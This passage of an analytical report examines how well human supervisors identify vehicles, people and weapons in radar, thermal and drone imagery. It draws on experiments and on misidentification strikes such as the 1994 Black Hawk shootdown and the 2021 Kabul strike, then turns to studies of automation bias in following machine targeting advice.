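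Ten people took part, nine of them airmen, mostly with flying experience. Each judged 1,560 simulated images from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along an aircraft's path into a detailed picture of the ground. The resolution was 2 or 4 feet (about 0.6 or 1.2 metres), so the launcher was about 22 or 11 resolution cells long. The researchers also varied the direction in which the launcher pointed, the number of trees, and the number of M-548s, from none to three. For each image, the operator said whether a launcher was present and how confident they were, then marked its position. A yes counted as a hit only if they marked the right vehicle.

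The operators did very well, with an average hit rate of 93 per cent, a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent and a d′ of 3.4. When they correctly reported that a launcher was present, they marked the launcher 99.3 per cent of the time and an M-548 only 0.5 per cent. Extra M-548s did not affect hits, false alarms or confidence, but two or three of them slowed the operators by about 300 milliseconds, perhaps only because there was more to look at. Accuracy was the same at both resolutions, although the operators were slower and less confident at the 4-foot resolution. They did slightly worse when the launcher pointed directly towards or away from the radar.

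These results are less reassuring than they look, because the M-548 was a poor confuser. It has tracks rather than wheels, carries no missile, and is less than half as long as the launcher. The two vehicles differ widely by O'Kane's measure. See and colleagues concluded that the M-548 "was not particularly confusing" and proposed using the M-520, a wheeled truck 9.8 metres long, in later work. They had chosen the M-548 because an Air Force database listed it as the launcher's confuser, and developers of automatic target recognition commonly used it to test their software. Passing such a test would show only that a program or a supervisor could reject an easy confuser.

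The mix of images also made the task easier than a supervisor's. Of the 312 different pictures, 240 contained a launcher, 60 contained a single M-548 and 12 contained no vehicle. No picture showed two or three cargo carriers without a launcher, so the operators never had to decide that a group of vehicles contained no target. The confusers were also all of one type, whereas traffic on an ordinary road is much more varied. Duncan and Humphreys, in laboratory experiments with letters that See and colleagues review, found that a target is harder to find when the objects around it differ from one another, since people can dismiss identical objects more or less together.

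### The Black Hawk shootdown of 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. The pilots had flown past the helicopters to identify them by eye and mistaken them for Hinds, Soviet-designed helicopters that Iraq flew. The GAO, Congress's audit office, later reviewed the Air Force board's investigation in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997).

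The F-15s were enforcing a ban on Iraqi flights. According to a timeline in The Virginian-Pilot, they entered the zone at 11:20, and two minutes later the lead pilot's radar locked on to the helicopters from 40 miles away. The pilots said they tried and failed to identify the helicopters by sending a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They reported this twice to an AWACS, a radar aircraft controlling flights in the area. Its crew knew that Black Hawks were in the zone, and from about 11:25 its screens showed the helicopters' friendly replies, but nobody on board told the F-15 pilots.

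The lead pilot made the visual pass at 11:28. Stars and Stripes (1994), citing the official findings, reported that the F-15 flew past at 450 knots, 1,000 feet to the side of the helicopters and 500 feet above them. At that speed it would have been within 500 metres of a hovering helicopter for about three seconds. These Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks, which made them look somewhat like the Hind. In terms of Biederman's theory, the tanks added a large part to the outline, roughly where a Hind has its stub wings. The American markings would have identified the helicopters, but GAO judged that the pilots were unlikely to have detected them on a single pass at that speed and distance.

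The pilots could see two helicopters with an ambiguous outline, and the rest of the identification must have come from what they expected. They did not know that friendly helicopters were in the area. As the first fighters to arrive, they had to make sure that no hostile aircraft were there. The electronic check had failed, and the AWACS had not mentioned any friendly traffic.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much such expectations can matter. Suppose two pilots get equally good views of a helicopter whose outline is three times as likely to be seen on a Hind as on a Black Hawk. A pilot who thought beforehand that the two types were equally likely should end up 75 per cent sure that it is a Hind. A pilot who thought that 19 out of 20 unidentified helicopters there were Iraqi should end up 98 per cent sure. If the second pilot's belief about the traffic is wrong, a three-second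 look will hardly correct it.

The second pilot also made a pass but could not positively identify the helicopters, and did not tell the leader this.

GAO said the Air Force board's president was wrong to blame the missing electronic reply on the Black Hawks' use of the wrong code. The board's report also left out the pilots' duty to report any unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, the command post aboard the AWACS, which had the authority to stop the encounter. A senior officer had reminded fighter pilots of that duty about a week earlier. Officials of the operation told GAO that they saw no reason for the pilots' urgency to engage. The pilots therefore could have had more time and could have consulted the Airborne Command Element.

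The case is relevant to supervisors even though no software proposed these targets. An unanswered electronic query had already suggested that the helicopters were hostile, and the pilots looked at them with that in mind. Among hundreds of corrective measures, the military began to list Black Hawk flight times in the daily order that pilots receive. This gives pilots better information before they look, though it doesn't improve their ability to recognize aircraft by sight.

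### What training improves

Training can make soldiers much better at reading thermal images. O'Kane and O'Connor (1998), in *Strategy for combat vehicle thermal recognition training*, tested software that teaches the shape and position of a vehicle's heat sources, chiefly its engine and exhaust. In an experiment with 109 soldiers at Fort Hood, Texas, the software significantly improved their recognition of combat vehicles.

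How people practise also matters. In *Object Identification Errors Can be Predicted from Attention Biases Acquired During Training*, Keebler, Higgins and Bohil (2013) showed one group line drawings of tanks together with their names. Another group saw the same drawings but had to guess each name before learning the answer, and made significantly fewer errors on the test that followed. Everyone then sorted cards with the same drawings into groups. For those who had guessed, the sorting predicted half of the identification errors. People apparently group the tanks in their minds without being told to, and then confuse tanks within a group. An instructor could use a sorting exercise to find out which pairs a particular supervisor needs to practise.

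Dyer and O'Kane provide the most detailed evidence on how far such gains extend to vehicles that soldiers have not practised. They ran three experiments, with 24, 35 and 67 soldiers, using real thermal images of 14 vehicles from eight angles and at four simulated ranges. Each experiment taught soldiers six or eight of the vehicles and tested them on ten, before and after training. Scores on thermal images rose by an average of 34 percentage points for the vehicles they had practised and by 6 points for the others. The two tests were identical, so those 6 points may come partly from seeing the same pictures twice. In the second and third experiments, the average time soldiers took on a thermal image also fell, from 15 seconds to under 8.

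The skill carried over unevenly to new views of the same vehicles. Soldiers who had practised on distant images scored 85 per cent on near ones, while those who had practised on near images scored 71 per cent on distant ones. At the longer ranges they identified only 53 per cent of BMPs, a Soviet infantry fighting vehicle. Soldiers who practised on distant images needed about twice as many sessions to reach the same standard.

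In another experiment, soldiers trained on night images in which hot areas appeared white, then took a test with images in which hot areas appeared black. They identified 88 per cent of vehicles in the night images and 79 per cent in the day images. Reversing the colours does not change the pattern of heat, but sunlight does, by warming the turret and making parts of the suspension look cool by comparison. For the training images, the researchers had run every vehicle for 20 minutes and left its engine idling, so the soldiers did not learn what the same vehicle looks like after a cold night under a net. If a training set shows each vehicle against its own background, trainees may learn to recognise the backgrounds instead of the vehicles.

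Feedback helped most when it let soldiers see their mistake. One group worked at its own pace, and after each error the program showed a picture of the vehicle they had named next to the one they had been looking at. Another group had a few seconds for each image and learned only whether each answer was right. On the black-hot images, the first group scored 88 per cent and the second 79. A targeting display could likewise show the proposed tank next to the vehicles people most often mistake for it.

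People who scored best before the course still tended to score best after it, and some stopped improving well below the pass mark. Some confusions persisted even after extensive practice, especially for front and rear views. An army that wants reliable supervisors may therefore have to select them as well as train them.

How well soldiers identified a vehicle also depended on which other vehicles they had to tell it apart from. In the first experiment, they learned eight vehicles in groups of two or three and had to score at least 79 or 85 per cent on a test of each group. When all eight then appeared together, scores dropped to between 44 and 78 per cent, depending on the vehicle. Soldiers who could tell A from B and D from E could not necessarily tell A from D. A supervisor who moves to a new theatre must also distinguish targets from unfamiliar trucks, buses and farm machines, so a pass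 on the old set of vehicles no longer shows how well that supervisor can identify even the vehicles in that set.

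## How well people judge identity, weapons and civilian status from the air

A tank is a military vehicle no matter who drives it, but a man walking along a road may be a commander, a farmer or a guard. A supervisor who receives a proposal to attack a person may have to decide whether the person has been correctly identified, whether they are armed, and whether the law permits an attack. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others, because a commander may be unarmed and a shopkeeper in a lawless town may carry a rifle.

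A better image makes faces and rifles easier to recognise, but whether an attack is lawful depends on the person's role and conduct, which even a sharp image may not show. Someone digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or mending a water pipe. To find out which, the supervisor has to see the bomb, watch what happens next, or learn from another source who the person is. Until then, the person is legally presumed to be a civilian.

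### Recognising a person in drone footage

People recognise faces they know well even in poor video, because they have learned how those faces vary with light, angle and mood. With a stranger, they can only compare one image with another. Supervisors have rarely met the person a proposal names, so they usually have to make this harder comparison. *Person Identification from Drones by Humans* (2018), a review of the psychological research, reports an error rate of about 20 per cent when people compare good frontal photographs of strangers, often taken minutes apart.

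Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2017), in *Person identification from aerial footage by a remote-controlled drone*, tested how much worse people are at identifying others from the air. They flew a 300-gram drone beside a university football match, at no more than 15 metres, and recorded 14 players with its built-in camera and an added GoPro. They also photographed each player's face from about a metre away.

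In the first experiment, 40 students saw a face photograph above three stills from the drone and decided whether they showed the same man. The researchers excluded players a student already knew. With the built-in camera, students confirmed 48 per cent of true matches and rejected 73 per cent of false ones. With the GoPro, they confirmed 37 per cent and rejected 67 per cent.

If confirming a true match counts as a hit and confirming a false one as a false alarm, these averages give a d′ of about 0.6 for the built-in camera and 0.1 for the GoPro. The operators who searched radar images for missile launchers reached 3.4. The students rejected most false matches largely because they were reluctant to call any pair a match. A supervisor who judged this way would reject many wrong proposals but also at least half of the correct ones. Being readier to call pairs a match would not help much, because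 at a d′ of 0.6 a supervisor who confirmed 90 per cent of true matches would also confirm about three-quarters of the false ones.

The GoPro recorded more than four times as many pixels per frame as the built-in camera, but students did worse with its images. The researchers suggest the built-in camera may suit aerial views better, though they also showed the GoPro images slightly smaller. Either way, pixel count is a poor guide to whether people can recognise someone in a camera's footage.

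The next two experiments used viewers who knew some of the players. In the first, Bindemann and co-authors asked 17 university colleagues and 10 teammates who had missed the match to name the man in each set of stills. In the second, they showed ten-second video clips to 16 members of the football group, seven of whom had played in the match. Afterwards, everyone looked at the face photographs, so the researchers knew which players each viewer could recognise under good conditions.

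| Viewers and footage | Known players named correctly | Known players named as someone else | Unknown players named as someone familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues, stills | 8% | 16% | 15% |
| Teammates, stills | 36% | 27% | 19% |
| Football group, video | 33% | 9% | 31% |

In the remaining cases viewers gave no name. Although the teammates knew who usually played, they were wrong more than four times in ten when they named a player they knew. Of the seven men who watched a clip of themselves, three recognised themselves, three could not say who it was, and one gave another man's name.

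In the last experiment, 60 people who knew none of the players judged their sex, race and age. Half saw one drone still of each player, and the other half saw the face photographs. Viewers of the stills got the sex right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the photographs. For race the figures were 42 and 74 per cent, and for age, in ten-year bands, 27 and 46 per cent. All the players were men, so some viewers of the stills may have answered "female" because they expected a mixture, although viewers of the photographs hardly ever did. The experiment did not test whether people can tell adults from children, because the footage showed no children.

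According to the review, these results probably understate the difficulty in real operations, since military drones fly much higher and faster. But large drones also carry far more powerful lenses, so the difficulty depends on how much detail reaches the viewer, not on height alone. The stills from the built-in camera were 150 pixels high and showed the body as well as the face. If a player filled that height, his head would have been about 20 pixels high. In another experiment in the review, people matched 90 per cent of true pairs and rejected 86 per cent of false ones when both faces were 350 pixels wide. When one face was only 8 pixels wide, the figures fell to 48 and 60 per cent. The football results therefore apply reasonably well to footage in which a face is a couple of dozen pixels high, but poorly if it is a hundred.

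The viewers had no training either, but experience may not make much difference. *Person Identification from Drones by Humans* cites studies in which passport officers did no better than students at comparing strangers' faces, and police officers did no better with poor surveillance video. In more recent work, some experts outperformed novices but still made many errors.

According to the review, people need one to two seconds to compare two faces. Under time pressure they more often mistake two different people for the same person, an error that in targeting can get the wrong person killed. Comparing a frontal photograph with a side view makes this error 10 to 15 per cent more likely, so a file photograph helps most when the drone's view shows the person in a similar pose. At long distances people do better when they can see the body as well as the face. Gait seems to add little. When researchers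 hid the gait of familiar people in poor surveillance video, recognition fell by about 5 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent when they hid the face.

Researchers have studied software much more than human viewers. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 150 papers from ten years on programs that detect and identify people from the air. The 2018 review found only one study that had tested human viewers with drone footage, the one at the football match.

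### Telling weapons from harmless objects

Police shootings of unarmed people prompted most of the psychological research on mistaking other objects for weapons. In 2001 the psychologist Keith Payne reported that people mistake tools for guns more often just after seeing a Black face. Joshua Correll and colleagues then found a similar bias in a simulated shooting task. *Anger, race, and the neurocognition of threat* reviews both studies and notes that participants in the shooting task were quicker to shoot armed Black targets than armed White ones.

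Payne had called the error "misperceiving a weapon", but the experiments did not show whether people saw a gun or just pressed the wrong key in haste. Payne, Shimizu and Jacoby (2005), in *Mental control and visual illusions*, tried to distinguish the two. They showed 33 students a Black or White face for a fifth of a second, then a gun or a tool for a tenth of a second, then a pattern of dots to mask it. The students had half a second to answer. They called a tool a gun 11 per cent of the time after a Black face and 9 per cent after a White one.

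The researchers modelled each answer as the result of one of two processes. With probability D, the person correctly distinguishes the object. Otherwise the person falls back on a leaning and answers "gun" with probability A. The chance of calling a tool a gun is then

P = A × (1 − D).

The face had no effect on how well students told guns from tools (D was 0.83 after both Black and White faces). It did change how often they answered "gun" when they couldn't tell (A was 0.63 after Black faces and 0.48 after White ones). With these values, the formula predicts that students would mistake tools for guns 10.7 per cent of the time after Black faces and 8.2 per cent after White ones, close to the observed rates. In signal detection terms, the face shifted the students' criterion rather than their sensitivity.

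After each answer, the students rated their confidence, with no time limit. They were very sure of their correct answers and knew almost at once when they had made a mistake. In a second experiment, 33 other students could answer again at their own pace after the object had disappeared. False reports of guns fell from about 15 per cent to under 2 per cent after Black faces, and from about 11 to about 3 per cent after White ones, according to Ohio State University's *Whites more likely to misidentify tools as guns*.

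A few seconds and a chance to undo the choice will remove most errors that a supervisor makes by pressing the wrong button in haste. But the photographs were clear, and a grainy object on a screen is a different problem. Payne and colleagues compare it with the illusion in which arrowheads make one line look longer than another, which looking longer does not dispel. If expectation has filled in the missing detail of a blurred object, the supervisor may be just as sure of a wrong answer after ten minutes, and needs a better image or another source.

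The time limits also differ greatly. According to *The Weapons Identification Task*, experiments of this kind usually give people 450 to 550 milliseconds. That is closer to what a soldier faces at a checkpoint than to what a supervisor faces, even one with only a minute or two for each proposal.

*Understanding racial bias through electroencephalography* describes a study closer to the military setting, in which Fleming and colleagues found that North American cadets fired faster and more accurately at armed men in traditional Arab clothing than at other armed targets. The cadets also more often mistook harmless objects for guns when the men holding them were dressed this way. They needed less evidence to see a weapon on these men, so they missed fewer weapons but put unarmed men at greater risk. Having a weapon to hand may also make people more likely to see one. Intagliata, in *Gun-Toting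 Increases Bias to See Guns Toted*, describes an experiment in which people who held a toy gun were more likely to report seeing a gun than people who held a foam ball. Whether controlling a missile over a data link has the same effect is an open question.

All these experiments used views from the ground. Some of the evidence on views from above comes from drone analysts, who have reported that even state-of-the-art military video can be too poor for them to tell a shovel from a rifle. Leachtenauer's rule that a distinguishing feature must span one or two line pairs, or two to four pixels, makes this plausible. If the feature is a magazine or a blade about 10 centimetres across, each pixel must cover no more than 2.5 to 5 centimetres of ground.

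*Above the law* (Krebs, 2023) describes a fatal misidentification in Gaza. In January 2009, Israeli soldiers ordered members of the Al-Samouni family to gather in one house, where about 100 people spent the night. The next morning, five men stepped outside to collect firewood. Commanders watching grainy drone images in a war room mistook the long pieces of wood for rocket-propelled grenades and ordered the shelling of the men and then the house, killing 21 people. The battalion on the ground knew about the order to gather there, which would have suggested a harmless explanation for a group of men at the door. A commander with only the drone image had little evidence that the objects were not weapons.

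### How people treat someone they cannot identify

Often nobody knows who a person near a target is. In *What I don't know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024) studied how people decide in that situation. In 2016 they asked 464 Americans to read about a US pilot in Iraq who had followed an ISIS chemical weapons maker to a farmhouse. Someone else was already inside. The pilot could kill both with a missile or let both live. The story had seven versions, each with a different description of the second person.

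The share of readers who said the pilot should fire was 78 per cent when the second person was an ISIS soldier, 24 per cent when he was an innocent farmer, and 58.5 per cent when the story gave no information about him. Readers also rated this unknown person as more deserving of death than any of the civilians, including a farmer who profited from the war and a man who shared ISIS's extremist views.

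This seems to be because many people took the stranger for an enemy. In a later sample of 93 Americans, 61 per cent thought he belonged to ISIS, and the average estimate of the probability was 58 per cent. That belief nearly accounts for the result. If readers weighed the soldier and farmer cases by a 58 per cent chance that he was a soldier, we would expect about 55 per cent to favour firing.

Danielson and colleagues call this a deadly bias because the story contains no evidence about the stranger, which overstates the case a little. A man in a farmhouse with a weapons maker is more likely to be an associate than a man picked at random, and 50 per cent is not an obviously neutral starting point. However, varying the stranger's distance from the target in a separate test made no difference, so readers do not seem to have reasoned carefully from his position. Support for firing also did not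 depend only on assumed guilt. In another group, 40 per cent favoured firing when the story put the chance of his being in ISIS at exactly 50 per cent, and 30 per cent did so when he was certainly a civilian.

The pattern held when Americans were asked about a war between two invented countries, but not among British participants. Only 32.5 per cent of the British participants would have fired on the unknown person, which was not reliably different from their rates for the known civilians. They were also less inclined to agree with statements such as "In war, everything and anything is fair game". Among both Americans and Britons, people who agreed with such statements were more willing to fire.

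All the participants were members of the public who read a short text. They saw no images, had no legal training and bore no responsibility for the outcome. Soldiers might be more careful, as trained police appear to be less racially biased than civilians in shooting tasks. They might also be less careful, as the researchers found some evidence that Americans with ties to the military were more willing to fire. For the participants, firing also meant accepting a second death as a side effect, whereas a supervisor may have to decide whether the unknown person is a target. Military rules warn against making that decision on appearance alone. As Krebs notes, the US Defense Department's law of war manual calls it speculative to treat someone as a military objective merely for being a male of military age. The drone stills from the football match would often have been too poor to show whether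 someone was a male of military age.

### What overhead video leaves out

Video from above has gaps that are easy to forget because the picture looks complete, and Krebs describes several. A camera covers one place for a limited time, and zooming in on a suspect removes the surroundings. There is usually no sound, so a viewer cannot hear whether people are shouting orders or playing. Infrared cameras do not show colour. In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, at about two in the morning and killed 42 people. One of many failures that night was that their infrared sensors could not show the coloured markings and the flag that identified the building.

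Live video also draws attention away from other sources of information. Krebs cites an experiment by McGuirl, Sarter and Woods in which people used live aerial video to help direct the response to a simulated emergency. Nearly all of them missed important changes that were not visible in the video but could be learned from other sources. A supervisor may similarly spend most of the available time watching the screen, even with a telephone and a file of reports at hand.

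Viewers fill gaps in what they see with what they expect, as Israeli drone operators did when they mistook children for fighters in Gaza on 16 July 2014, during a war between Israel and Hamas. The day before, Israeli forces had bombed a container in a compound at Gaza's harbour because they suspected that Hamas kept ammunition in it, and they now had intelligence that Hamas fighters would gather there. At about four in the afternoon, the operators saw several figures run towards the container and identified them as fighters. A missile killed one of them. The others fled on to the public beach, where a second missile killed three more. The attack killed four boys of the Bakr family, aged ten and eleven, and injured four other children.

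Journalists' photographs from the ground clearly show that the figures were children. The Israeli state later told the country's High Court that the forces could not have seen this in the drone video, and an expert who reviewed the recording said it would have been very difficult to tell. If that is right, the video contained almost no information about age, and the operators must have based their judgement that the figures were adults on something else. A naval intelligence officer involved in the strike insisted that "a child and a man do not run the same way". Apart from this impression, the only visual sign the state cited was that the figures moved swiftly, as children on a beach often do.

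The operators could have looked for other evidence. The forces believed that a fence and a guarded gate kept everyone except Hamas out of the compound, but as far as Krebs could establish, nobody used the drone to check. The drone team noticed three or four figures, perhaps because the camera had zoomed in on the suspects, but the missiles hit eight children. After the first missile, the operators asked over the radio where the compound ended because they were worried about civilians on the beach. Apparently nobody had answered when the second missile was fired.

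Krebs attributes much of this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. That explanation fits the cases, but it was made in hindsight, and Krebs deliberately chose strikes that investigators had already blamed on the misreading of aerial images. The cases show how such mistakes happen but not how often, because nobody has published a comparable set of strikes in which the same methods led to the right answer.

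### Long observation and the Kabul strike

Much of this evidence comes from brief or single views, whereas drones can circle for hours and look from several sides. Krebs accepts that they supply essential information about targets and civilians nearby. Longer views helped in some of the experiments, as they did for the observers in the French field trials who followed a single approaching vehicle. At the football match, viewers of the moving footage gave the wrong name to 9 per cent of the players they knew, compared with 26 per cent for teammates who saw stills from the same camera. When they named a player they knew, they were right about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for those who saw stills. Viewers of the moving footage were no better at recognising that a player was a stranger to them.

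Watching for longer also gives operators more chance to see a man do something that shows whether he is a fighter or a civilian, such as firing a mortar or collecting his children from school. The operators at Gaza's harbour attacked as soon as the figures entered the compound, and a few more minutes of watching might have shown them that the figures were playing a game.

The American strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 is a hard case for this argument because the observers had plenty of time. Three days earlier, a bomb at the city's airport had killed many people, and intelligence reports warned of another attack, this one using a white Toyota Corolla and a motorcycle. Drone operators saw a white Corolla go to a compound they associated with the local branch of ISIS. Three or four drones followed it for about eight hours. The driver made several stops, picked up and dropped off men, and carefully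 loaded containers. Analysts called the driving evasive and took the containers for explosives. A motorcycle appeared nearby. When the car entered a courtyard and someone shut the gate, the analysts concluded that the attackers were preparing to set out, and a missile destroyed the car.

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer who worked for an aid organisation, and the containers held water. The strike killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children. US Central Command's investigators named confirmation bias as a likely cause.

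Eight hours of video did not help because almost everything in it fitted both an aid worker and a bomber. An aid worker on errands stops often, gives colleagues lifts and loads heavy containers carefully. Such observations should not change the probability of an attack, but small misjudgements about them add up, so watching for longer can make an analyst more confident without improving accuracy. Suppose an analyst starts with a 5 per cent belief that a driver is a bomber and then sees ten things that are equally likely for a bomber and an aid worker. If the analyst judges each of them to be one and a half times as likely for a bomber, the belief rises to about 75 per cent.

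Using more drones did not produce independent judgments either, since everyone watching knew about the report of a white Corolla. This is close to a common-source error, although the report may have been true of another car. A second analyst who had not read it could have described the driver's day without looking for a bomb. Krebs recommends that analysts pass their disagreements on to decision-makers, and that armed forces routinely compare video with other kinds of information. The released parts of the investigation contain no sign that anyone checked the car's number plate or tried to identify the driver.

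More viewing angles helped little at the end, when trees and an overhanging roof hid parts of the courtyard. One analyst noticed further movement from the house, but too late to react. After commanders had approved the strike, a new intelligence report said that the attackers would wait until the next day. That would have left time to find out more about the driver, but those involved did not want to lose sight of the car.

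## How a machine's proposal changes the supervisor's judgement

The analysts who followed Zemari Ahmadi's car through Kabul mistook ordinary errands for an attack because they were looking for a white Corolla described in a report. A machine's proposal can influence a supervisor in much the same way. By the time the supervisor looks closely at a vehicle, the software has already drawn a box around it and suggested what it is. Experiments on how people use such advice seem to contradict each other. In some, people abandoned correct answers to follow worthless advice, and in others they trusted a machine less than a human.

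### Following too much and following too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, and it can also lead to deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988 after disregarding correct information from the ship's combat system.

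Researchers measure automation bias on cases where the machine's advice is wrong and algorithm aversion on cases where it is right, so less of one does not necessarily mean more of the other. Suppose a program makes 100 proposals, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and four supervisors check them.

| Supervisor | Wrong proposals approved, out of 20 | Right proposals refused, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
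| Approves everything | 20 | 0 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 80 |
| Approves every second proposal without looking | 10 | 40 |
| Looks, and can usually tell | 2 | 4 |

A supervisor who rejects every proposal shows no automation bias, because they never follow wrong advice, but they are useless because they reject all the right advice too. One who approves every second proposal, whatever its merits, tends to accept about half of the wrong ones and reject about half of the right ones. That supervisor has both high automation bias and high aversion, which is a counterexample to Kahn and colleagues' view that the first rules out the second. A study that reports only how rarely people followed wrong advice therefore doesn't show whether they could tell it from right advice or were simply reluctant to follow any advice.

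Whether a refusal is excessive also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a program is right 80 per cent of the time and the supervisor cannot make out anything in the image, its proposal is four times as likely to be right as wrong. A supervisor who thinks a wrong strike is more than four times as bad as a missed target should still refuse. An experimenter who counts every refusal of a correct proposal as aversion will count that caution as a mistake.

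### Random advice from a robot

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants flew 12 simulated drone missions. In each mission, they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried and how sure they were.

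A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. The participant answered again, heard the robot's reaction, and decided whether to fire a missile. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. The robot had told participants that it could process images but could make mistakes, and they got no feedback on their answers during the task.

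| | Experiment 1: 135 students | Experiment 2: 423 US adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
| Decisions on the missile that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |

When the robot agreed, people kept their answer about 98 per cent of the time, so nearly all the loss of accuracy came from the half of the trials in which it disagreed. The 41 per cent accuracy in the second experiment is worse than chance, as expected if people are right about two-thirds of the time at first and then reverse about two-thirds of their answers when random advice contradicts them.

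Holbrook and colleagues remark that participants might have worked out that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half the time, but this would have been difficult. A participant who was right 72 per cent of the time would disagree with an equally accurate robot in about 40 per cent of trials, or roughly five out of 12, if the two made their mistakes independently. This robot disagreed in six, and one extra disagreement is not enough to show that it was faulty.

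The participants also had a reason to switch. In the second experiment they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.9, and the larger that gap, the more willing they were to reverse their decisions. Deferring to a better judge is sensible, but they mistakenly believed the robot was one without any evidence of its performance. A supervisor who never finds out which past proposals were wrong similarly lacks evidence of how well the machine performs.

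Participants who kept their first answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence in it at about 66 out of 100, compared with about 50 for those who reversed. Participants were also less likely to reverse when they had first said "ally" than when they had said "enemy", so the robot's disagreement was less likely to lead them to approve a strike than to call one off. The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized humanoid had no more influence than the same figure on a screen, and participants reversed 65 per cent of the time with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box, compared with 68 per cent with the animated humanoid.

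The experiment tested memory for a symbol, though, and Holbrook and colleagues say it was not meant to model how armed forces identify targets. Participants could not tell from the final photograph whether it had earlier carried a tick or a tilde, so those who doubted the robot had no way to check. A supervisor, by contrast, can often zoom in, replay the video or open a file. The results therefore apply best to supervisors who have no further evidence to check, for instance because the object is too far away for a person to identify.

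### Friendly and enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten real rounds with seven or ten seconds for each. The features were partly covered in the five easier real rounds, and a feature could be completely hidden in the five harder ones.

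Participants answered, received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. In about one round in nine, no recommendation came and the first answer stood. The adviser was described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst that had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. The advice was right or wrong at random under every description.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure is not directly comparable with the 58 and 67 per cent in the robot experiments, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, while Horowitz and Kahn counted every round with advice, including those in which the adviser agreed. Random advice on a two-way choice contradicts about half of all first answers. If people hardly ever changed an answer that the adviser agreed with, they must have changed their answer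 in about 46 per cent of disagreements.

More skilled participants were less likely to change their answer after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right did so 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. Participants switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds than in the easier ones, and describing the adviser as extensively tested raised switching by nearly 2 points.

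Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in what people already knew about AI, which they measured with an index combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. With other factors held constant, the probability of people changing their answer on an AI's advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top. They interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, and that more knowledge corrects this.

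The curve may well be real, but it measures how often people changed their answers, and a change from wrong to right counts the same as a change from right to wrong. The top end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They also analysed right and wrong advice separately, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could always check the answer against a guide.

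During practice, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the civilians 52 per cent. There were only two options, so the civilians did barely better than chance, even with no time limit and feedback after every answer. Many of them had either not understood the task or not tried very hard.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These rates are low partly because the trials counted seem to include those in which the AI's advice was right, where following wrong advice was impossible. Each person had five easier rounds, and the AI gave the advice in about four-ninths of them. That comes to some 524 rounds for the cadets and 1,560 for the civilians, very close to the 516 and 1,592 trials on which the percentages are based. The totals therefore seem to include every easier round with AI advice,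 and in about half of those rounds the advice was right.

The statistical model in the same paper uses only the rounds with wrong advice, where the rates are roughly twice as high. Those rounds still include people whose first answer was already wrong, and the advice could not mislead them because it agreed with them. Dividing the rates by the share of right first answers in the practice rounds roughly estimates how often wrong advice overturned a right answer.

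| Rate at which people switched to the AI's wrong answer | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Of those in which the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Of those in which the advice was wrong and the first answer right (estimate) | about 11% | about 35% |

The last row assumes that people were as accurate under time pressure as in practice, which is doubtful for both groups. It still matters most for a supervisor, because it describes a person giving up a right answer.

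The figures for aversion have a bigger problem. Kahn and colleagues put aversion at 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians, and conclude that people were far more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. For the cadets, 44.4 per cent is 229 trials, but the AI's advice was correct in only about 258 trials. If the cadets had refused correct advice in all 229, they would have turned down almost nine in ten pieces of correct advice.

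However, a cadet who already had the right answer had nothing to change. At 77 per cent accuracy, that would have been the case in about 199 of the 258 trials, leaving only about 59 in which a cadet could have rejected the AI's advice. Most of the 229 must therefore be cadets who agreed with the AI and kept their answer. The paper describes an analysis limited to advice that contradicted the first answer, but its counts do not fit that description. The published totals do not show whether the true rate of aversion was high or low. They also do not support the finding that aversion was the much more common fault, or that cadets and civilians were equally prone to it.

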